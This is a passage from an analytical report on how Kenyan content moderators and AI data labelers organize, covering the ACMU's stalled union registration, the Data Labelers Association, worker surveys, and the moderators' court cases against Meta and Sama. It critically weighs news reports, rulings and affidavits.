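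Registration has been the union's main obstacle. About a year after the vote, Oyange, its secretary, told Nonprofit Quarterly that the organizers had drafted a constitution and submitted their papers, but the ministry had not replied. No public report since then has confirmed that the union is registered. The ACMU still campaigns and does research, but it needs legal status to negotiate a collective agreement with employers. Fairwork, a research project that rates companies' working conditions, reported in its statement *In Memory of Ladi Anzaki Olubunmi* (2025) that the moderators had no collective bargaining unit.

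Oyange blames the delay on an alliance of technology companies, outsourcing firms and the government. His evidence is that managers of outsourcing firms began posting pictures of themselves with cabinet secretaries after the union's announcement. The pictures are poor evidence of a plan to block the union, and the delay could be ordinary bureaucracy. He also claims, more plausibly, that officials see the firms as investors who create jobs and worry that a union would scare them off.

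He also believes that companies have blacklisted him. He heard nothing after a promising interview in 2023, and a contact at the company said it rejected him because his name was all over the internet as a campaigner. This is one person's secondhand account, but it is specific and would be a strong warning to anyone thinking of joining.

### The Data Labelers Association

Kinyua, Asia and Ephantus Kanyugi founded the Data Labelers Association (DLA) as an association rather than a trade union. Kinyua, who started labeling in 2017, told BMZ Digital.Global in *5 Questions for…Joan Kinyua* that she had to keep her accuracy at 95% or more every day. If she scored 94%, she said, she lost the incentive payment and had to work a Saturday shift.

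The push to organize formally came from abroad. In August 2024, Kinyua and other labelers attended a workshop in Nairobi arranged by German and Kenyan moderators. The moderators from Essen, in Germany, had won breaks away from the screen and special glasses to reduce eye strain. These gains were small, but the Kenyans had nothing like them and concluded that they needed a legally recognized organization first. The Essen workers' council continued to advise them. Siasa Place, a Kenyan civic organization, introduced them to people working on policy, and the lawyer Mercy Mutemi taught them about their rights.

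The DLA launched on 13 February 2025. DAIR, the AI Now Institute and Turkopticon, an organization of workers on Amazon's task platform, helped pay for the event, and the Data Workers' Inquiry helped with planning and publicity. In her account of the launch, Kinyua writes that the founders underestimated how much money and staff they would need afterwards, and that publicity did not by itself change working conditions.

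By June 2026 the DLA had 1,100 members, according to WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026). They come from different companies and platforms, so the association isn't tied to Sama. 404 Media's *'AI Is African Intelligence'* reports that it wants better pay and benefits, mental health care and an end to harsh confidentiality agreements. The association runs training and mental health workshops, offers legal help, and has joined a campaign against a business bill that it says would make exploitation easier.

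In their podcast, Aaliyah and Omar ask Kinyua and Kanyugi how they built the association and what they need from companies and governments. Omar, who has worked for the outsourcing firm Telus International since 2017, calls for official recognition of moderation as an occupation. Without it, he says, years of moderating look like a gap on a CV. Kenyan labelers have the same difficulty. Edwin Mwaura, a labeler with eight years' experience, told WageIndicator that employers outside the industry place no value on it.

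### Mapping the industry and surveying its workers

From August 2024 to March 2025, the ACMU also worked with PersonalData.IO, a Swiss organization that helps people access their data, to find out how large the industry is. The union members listed companies they knew, including ones that operate under several names, and the researchers added information from corporate websites. Pidoux and colleagues identified 17 firms, headquartered in Africa (six), North America (five), Europe (four), the Middle East (one) and Southeast Asia (one). Ten of the firms currently operate in Africa, together covering 43 of its 55 countries.

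The map is useful as a list of companies and clients. The figure of 43 countries is less certain because many of these firms also run call centers, so an office in a country does not prove that anyone there labels data. The staff numbers are unusable because they include more than three million employees for one firm, Africashore.

The partners then circulated an anonymous questionnaire through the union's network and received 81 responses. Most respondents were former moderators in Kenya, and only three were exclusively labelers. Among those who answered each question:

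- 42 of 58 earned $500 a month or less, compared with a Kenyan average of $590.
- 38 of 62 worked more than eight hours a day, although only 27 of 61 had contracts for such long hours.
- 52 of 63 reported fear of reprisal for speaking up, and 42 reported strict confidentiality agreements.

Pidoux and colleagues do not claim that the sample is representative. Of the 68 people who named an employer, 48 named Sama, so the results reflect conditions at Sama much more than conditions across Africa. But respondents from Majorel also often reported low pay and fear of reprisal, which makes it less likely that one bad employer explains these complaints.

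AlgorithmWatch, an organization that studies automated decision-making, published another survey in *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya’s Content Moderators* (2026). The survey was distributed through encrypted Telegram and WhatsApp groups. AlgorithmWatch gives no sample size or percentages, so the survey is best treated as a collection of testimonies. Workers describe software that scores their speed, accuracy and idle time, and say these scores affect bonuses, shifts and contract renewals. A moderator from Tigray said the system flagged ambiguous material about the war, and that this lowered reviewers' scores and bonuses.

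The most distinctive complaint is about "the bench". Workers on the bench get no pay but have to remain available in case work resumes, which lets a company keep trained staff in reserve. One woman said her employer, a large American outsourcing firm, had benched her for months at a time, and another said the same firm never called her back.

The DLA's own survey with WageIndicator, which collects wage data, received 57 responses during the 2026 layoffs. Women had earned an average of about 21,850 shillings in the previous month from their main platform or employer, and men about 26,100. Most respondents earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men, and no women, reached WageIndicator's "Living Tariff", which adds costs such as internet access and electricity to basic living expenses. Nine in ten respondents were worried about their future.

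### Gains and obstacles

The associations' gains so far are modest. The DLA says CloudFactory, another outsourcing firm in Kenya, now offers three- and six-month contracts on new projects, and counts this as progress. Kinyua helped develop Kenya's first model contract for AI data workers and a voluntary code of conduct, according to the biography accompanying Kinyua's 2025 talk, *Building Ethical AI from the Ground Up*. Companies can ignore a voluntary code, but workers can at least compare their own terms with the model contract. Kanyugi says the DLA met and trained around 30,000 workers in six months. If that is right, the DLA has reached far more people than it has signed up.

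Oyange told Nonprofit Quarterly that the ACMU's publicity brought "a slight improvement", but only temporarily and in one market. He thinks conditions generally got worse after Majorel merged with Teleperformance, a larger outsourcing firm.

Short contracts make organizing difficult. In the survey by Pidoux and colleagues, 15 of 63 workers had contracts of less than three months, 14 of them at Sama, and 20 of 55 had renewed theirs at least three times. An employer that dislikes an organizer on such a contract can let it expire without having to justify a dismissal. Jobs are also scarce. One organizer told BusinessLIVE (2023) that many moderators were breadwinners who would struggle to find other work.

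Confidentiality agreements stop workers from comparing conditions, and some workers do not have a copy of what they signed. In their audit, Tighanimine and colleagues requested contracts and confidentiality agreements that employers had never given workers. For migrants, losing a job can also mean losing the right to stay in Kenya. Citizen Digital's *Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT content moderators in Kenya finally unionise* reported that when moderators voted for the union, Malgwi accused Sama and Facebook of withholding pay and threatening people's immigration status.

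Even with a registered union and a willing employer, clients could still take their work elsewhere. Fairwork notes that outsourcing firms are afraid of losing contracts, which gives them a reason to resist anything that raises costs or draws attention. Online platforms can also leave, as Remotasks did in 2024. After Meta left Sama in 2026, some workers who met the DLA were planning to try other platforms, and others were preparing to leave Nairobi because they could no longer afford to live there.

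## The court cases against Meta and Sama

Former Facebook moderators have two cases against Meta and Sama in Kenya's Employment and Labour Relations Court (ELRC). Daniel Motaung filed the first in May 2022, and a group led by Kiana Monique Arendse filed the second in March 2023. Both are petitions, the Kenyan form of suit for violations of constitutional rights. Much of the argument since then has been about whether Meta should be a party to the cases, and no court has yet made a final finding on the moderators' main allegations.

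### Motaung's petition

Motaung signed his contract with Sama in February 2019, at 60,000 shillings a month. Within months he led colleagues in an attempt to organize and strike, and Sama dismissed him that August. He alleges that the firm sacked him for trying to form a union, according to The Standard's *Court rules Meta can be sued over moderator sackings*. Sama says the dismissal was lawful.

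Motaung brought the petition for himself and other current and former moderators, and it covers much more than his dismissal. Nothias's *Jurisdiction over Meta Inc. in Kenyan Courts* lists allegations of human trafficking, irregular pay, poor mental health support, union busting and privacy violations. Motaung wants moderators in Nairobi to get the same mental health support that Facebook gives employees elsewhere. Kenya's Court of Appeal noted in *Meta Platforms, Inc & another v Motaung & another* (2023) that he requested 16 remedies, including a declaration that Sama and Meta had violated the moderators' constitutional rights.

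Sama replied that a foreigner living outside Kenya had no right to bring the petition, and that he could not sue for people he had not named. Meta said it was a foreign company that did not trade in Kenya and had never employed him.

### The 2023 redundancies

Arendse and her co-petitioners say the 2023 redundancies were a sham. They argue that their jobs still existed, since Facebook still needed moderators. They say Meta and Sama wanted to get rid of all 260 moderators because Motaung had sued. They also say Meta hired Majorel on condition that it took nobody from Sama, and that Majorel turned down qualified applicants for this reason.

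Sama answers that it abolished every moderation post and held four consultation meetings. Majorel says that it chose its own recruits and that people other than Sama's moderators could do the work. Meta says it had no say in the redundancies because it was not a party to the contracts.

Much of this dispute depends on who the employer was. If it was Sama alone, the jobs disappeared when Sama lost the contract and left content moderation, but if it was Meta, they only moved to another supplier. Sama's explanations didn't settle the question. According to the petitioners, its managers blamed Meta at the January meeting, but its written notice described leaving moderation as Sama's own decision.

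The petitioners want their jobs back and a year's gross pay for unfair termination. Their other demands include:

- 10 million shillings each for unfair labor practices, 20 million for violations of constitutional rights and 20 million for harm to mental health;
- 1 million shillings from Meta and Majorel for each moderator whom Majorel refused to hire because of their time at Sama;
- a salary of 400,000 shillings a month, backdated to each person's first day;
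- lifelong treatment for mental health problems caused by the work;
- cancellation of their confidentiality agreements, and of the non-disparagement agreements that Sama asked them to sign on leaving.

The first three sums total 50 million shillings, of which 20 million is for mental harm. News reports describe the full 50 million as a claim for mental distress. The salary demand is more than six times the salary in Motaung's contract.

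News reports differ on how many people are suing. The case began with 43 petitioners, and others joined in April 2023. The list in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 182 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023) has 183 entries, with one name appearing twice. Reuters' *Kenya judge finds Meta is not in contempt of court* (2023) gives 184, The Standard gives 185, and Capital FM's *FB-owner faces Court setback as Kenyan Judge summons executives* gives 187. The figure of 187 probably comes from a 2024 appeal in which Sama faced 187 other parties, but three of those were companies (Majorel and two Meta companies).

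### Whether moderators can sue Meta in Kenya

Meta objected that Kenyan courts had no authority over companies based in California and Ireland, and that Sama alone had employed the moderators.

Kenyan procedure requires a claimant to get the court's permission before serving papers on a defendant abroad, and Motaung had not done so. He argued that he didn't need permission because Meta did business in Kenya, where it sold advertising and paid taxes. In February 2023 Judge Jacob Gakeri rejected that argument in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Ruling Petition No. E071 of 2022* (2023). Motaung had not shown that Meta had a registered office in Kenya, and most of his documents were printouts from the internet. Gakeri was "not satisfied" that the court had yet assumed jurisdiction over Meta.

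Gakeri nevertheless refused to remove Meta from the case. He held that whether Meta had supervised Motaung's work was a question of evidence. He also thought it fairer to let Motaung ask for permission late than to end his claim against Meta over a procedural failure. Nothias writes that the evidence of Meta's business in Kenya helped to persuade the judge, and that Motaung's lawyers successfully argued that Meta was a party to the employment contract. But the ruling went against Motaung on Meta's business in Kenya, and it left the question of the employment contract for trial.

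Meta appealed and asked for a pause while the appeal was pending. The Court of Appeal refused the pause in July 2023. In January 2024 Gakeri gave Motaung permission to serve Meta in the United States and Ireland.

Arendse's lawyers had avoided this problem by getting permission on the day they filed. In April 2023 Judge Mathews Nduma Nderi ruled that the ELRC could hear the moderators' claims against Meta. He reasoned that this would not apply Kenyan law abroad, because the alleged violations took place in Kenya, and that it made no difference whether the workplace was physical or virtual. He also held that a person in control of others can violate their rights without having a contract with them. The moderators might therefore be able to hold Meta liable even if Sama turns out to have been their only employer.

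### The order that called Meta the employer

When the Arendse petition arrived in March 2023, Nderi temporarily stopped the redundancies and barred Meta from replacing the moderators. In June another judge, Byram Ongaya, issued a broader order in the Employment and Labour Relations Court's *Arendse & 42 others v Meta Platforms, Inc & 3 others* (2023). He told Meta and Sama to keep the moderators' contracts in force until the case ended, provide proper psychiatric care and regularize migrants' immigration status.

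Ongaya also found that Meta was the moderators' "primary or principal" employer and Sama only its agent. He reasoned that Meta owned the work, supervised it through its own software and determined pay, while Sama provided the office and handled personnel matters. This fits what the moderators have said about the Single Review Tool. But Ongaya decided this question, the central one in the case, on thin evidence. He had struck out affidavits (sworn written statements) from Meta and Majorel over defects in their form, and nobody had shown him the contract between Meta and Sama.

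In August the parties agreed to confidential mediation by Willy Mutunga, a former chief justice of Kenya. They had 21 days, but the talks continued past that deadline and failed in October. The German broadcaster Deutsche Welle reported that the moderators had rejected an offer as too low. Their lawyer, Mercy Mutemi, said the companies kept asking for more time and then refused to accept responsibility. Both accounts may be true. The talks were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how reasonable the offer was.

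The moderators also asked the court to hold the companies in contempt. Mutemi said Sama had stopped paying her clients. *Loss and win for Meta and moderators* (Muthoni, 2024) reports that Sama said it was still paying everyone whose contract had not lapsed. In December 2023 Nderi found that Meta had not "deliberately and contemptuously" broken the court's order.

Nderi was less comfortable with Sama's conduct. Sama had put moderators on indefinite paid leave because it had no work for them, and he called this "a constructive termination", meaning that it amounted to dismissal. But he accepted that Sama had to balance the order against its own survival, as Business Daily reported in *Court dismisses contempt charges against Facebook owner Mark Zuckerberg*. Ranta's statement that Sama ignored court orders is therefore too simple, although the judge's remark about constructive termination gives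 it some support.

Foxglove, a British legal campaign group that supports the moderators, played down the contempt decision. Bizcommunity quoted its director, Martha Dark, as saying the most important ruling was still "the one we won in June". The June ruling lasted another nine months.

### Two appeal judgments on one day

On 20 September 2024, the same three appeal judges gave two judgments. In *Meta Platforms, Inc & 2 others v Motaung & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals against the rulings of February and April 2023. The judges said that whether Meta operated in Kenya and whether it employed the moderators were disputed facts that a court should decide after a full hearing.

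The moderators lost the other appeal. In *Samasource EPZ Limited t/a Sama v Meta Platforms, Incorporated & 186 others* (2024), Kenya's Court of Appeal set aside Ongaya's entire order, including the requirements on contracts, psychiatric care and immigration. The judges said his order was in effect a final judgment, made before anyone had tested the evidence. They found it was too early to decide whether Meta was the employer.

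The moderators kept Meta in the case that day, but they lost their interim protection and the only ruling that had called Meta their employer. Nothias describes only the first judgment, which makes the day sound like a clear defeat for Meta. The judges were consistent, since they left the same disputed facts for trial in both judgments. But the result was harsh for the moderators, who had gone without their old jobs for more than a year and now had to wait for a trial without any guarantee of pay or treatment.

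### Cross-examination in 2026

The next rulings were due on 12 February 2026, but the court postponed them. Naftali Wambalo, one of the petitioners, said the delays were adding to the psychological harm, as Capital FM reported in *Delay in Meta Moderators Case Sparks Outcry from Petitioners* (2026).

In April the ELRC ordered Laura O'Hanlon, a Meta director, to appear for cross-examination about her affidavit. According to Capital FM, the petitioners say she misled the court by stating that Meta took no part in hiring or dismissing moderators and that its moderation system had no surveillance features. Witnesses for Sama and for Kenya's occupational safety authorities must also answer questions. The court has joined the two petitions and refused Sama's request to throw out an amended version of Motaung's petition.

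Capital FM called the order a setback for Meta in its headline, and Mutemi said it opened the way to a full hearing. The order was procedural and did not decide whether O'Hanlon's statements were true. It still matters because she can now be questioned about what Meta controlled, an issue Ongaya tried to settle without hearing witnesses. As of April, no hearing date had been set. The press does not appear to have reported a hearing since, though one may have taken place.

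### The labelers' suit

Thirty other former workers sued Meta and Sama in 2026. Muthoni (2026) calls them moderators in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*, but much of the work they describe is labeling, including labeling video from Meta's smart glasses.

One worker, whom the court papers call MAE, says he started in 2017 and saw only sexual material on his first day of tasks. When he objected, he says, Sama gave him a confidentiality agreement to sign. He alleges that some of the material showed children, and that the glasses project later exposed workers to footage of bombings and gunfights. After the press reported on the project, Sama told staff not to speak to journalists. MAE lost his job on 30 April and believes Sama used the redundancies to suppress the workers' complaints. His accusation is much like the one in the Arendse petition, and Sama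 can again reply that its client had left.

The workers attached internal documents to their claim. A second worker, DHM, says shifts grew from eight hours to nine in June. The documents show the schedule growing from seven hours to eight hours and 26 minutes by 14 January, with the break cut from 46 minutes to 30. They support his complaint that shifts got longer, but not his dates or figures.

The group wants the court to cancel the confidentiality agreement, which has no end date, and to find that the companies violated the workers' rights. A separate exit form bars departing workers from discussing the job for five years. Muthoni reports a claim of 3.6 billion shillings, or 100 million each, but that total would fit 36 claimants, while 30 people at that rate would get 3 billion. Muthoni also reports denials from Meta and Sama, which were responses to the earlier moderators' case.

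### The Ethiopian case and the government's position

A third case, in a different court, concerns people harmed by Facebook posts. In December 2022 Abrham Meareg, Fisseha Tekle and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organization, petitioned the High Court over hateful content during the Tigray war. Meareg's father, a chemistry professor, was shot dead in November 2021, three weeks after the first Facebook post inciting people against him. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, writes that users had called the professor a snake and urged others to act quickly.

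The widely reported $1.6 billion claim comes from this case. The petitioners want Meta to put the money into a fund for victims of hateful content, and to employ enough moderators who know the relevant languages. Nothias's overview mistakenly labels this case *Arendse* and the redundancy case *Motaung*. The correct name for this case is *Meareg & 2 others v Meta Platforms, INC* (2025). In April 2025 Kenya's High Court rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts could not hear the case, and the parties were due back in court on 12 November 2026.

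The hate-speech case and the moderators' cases could support each other. Tigrinya-speaking moderators at Sama can describe how Facebook handled posts about the war, and their small number is relevant to whether Meta employed enough people to moderate those posts.

Gathimba argues that Kenya's government has effectively sided with Meta because it wants outsourcing jobs. The court record on the moderators' cases is more mixed. The lawyer for the attorney general and three ministries stayed neutral on whether the court could hear claims against Meta. But on the issue that most affected the moderators' income, she supported the companies' appeals against Ongaya's order, arguing that moderators whose contracts had lapsed would gain unjustly from an extension.

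Proposals to shield the clients of outsourcing firms from workers' suits have not ended these cases, and a Meta director has still been ordered to face questions. It is unclear whether any such proposal will become law. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Oversight Lab, an African human rights organization, called instead for compensation, investigations and tighter rules for outsourcing.

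### Sworn statements and published reports

Gebrekidan, Malgwi and Ranta, who wrote for the Data Workers' Inquiry, are petitioners in the Arendse case, as is Sonia Kgomo, a co-author of the two academic studies. Mathenge, Okinyi and Oyange are not listed as petitioners, which makes sense because they worked for other clients. The remaining Inquiry authors are not listed either, although Aaliyah and Omar are harder to rule out because they use single names.

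Gebrekidan swore an affidavit in the case more than a year before her report appeared, and Ongaya quoted it at length. He also used the letter extending her contract as evidence that Sama was acting for Meta. In the affidavit, she describes standing up and screaming at a live video of a killing, then seeing a counselor who mostly nodded and listened. She complains, as she does in the report, that the counselors were unqualified.

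These two accounts agree, which shows that she has been consistent but isn't independent confirmation. She also has trouble with dates in both. The affidavit puts the start of the Tigray war in November 2021, a year late.

The affidavit of Mahlet Yilma, another petitioner, is a more useful check. She too says she answered an advertisement for call center agents, though her offer letter said "Content Moderator". She reports a limit of 60 seconds per ticket and a daily load of 500 to 1,000 tickets, close to what Gebrekidan and Perrigo heard from others. She also has documents that predate the lawsuits. In October 2021, a psychiatrist diagnosed her with insomnia related to her changing shifts and recommended day work. Emails from 2019 concern an earlier request for day shifts, which she says Sama granted for only one week.

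Unlike a published report, an affidavit carries a legal penalty for lying. But the companies have not yet cross-examined the moderators on their affidavits, and the Court of Appeal overturned Ongaya's order largely because he relied on untested statements. The inquiry's reports are even less like courtroom evidence, since nobody in them spoke under oath.

The 2023 rulings came before the reports, and the two appeal judgments of 2024 do not cite the reports. Lawyers may have filed a report in court since then, but nothing public shows that they have. The cases could still affect future reports, because if the court cancels the confidentiality agreements, data workers in Nairobi will be able to describe their jobs with much less fear of being sued by a former employer.
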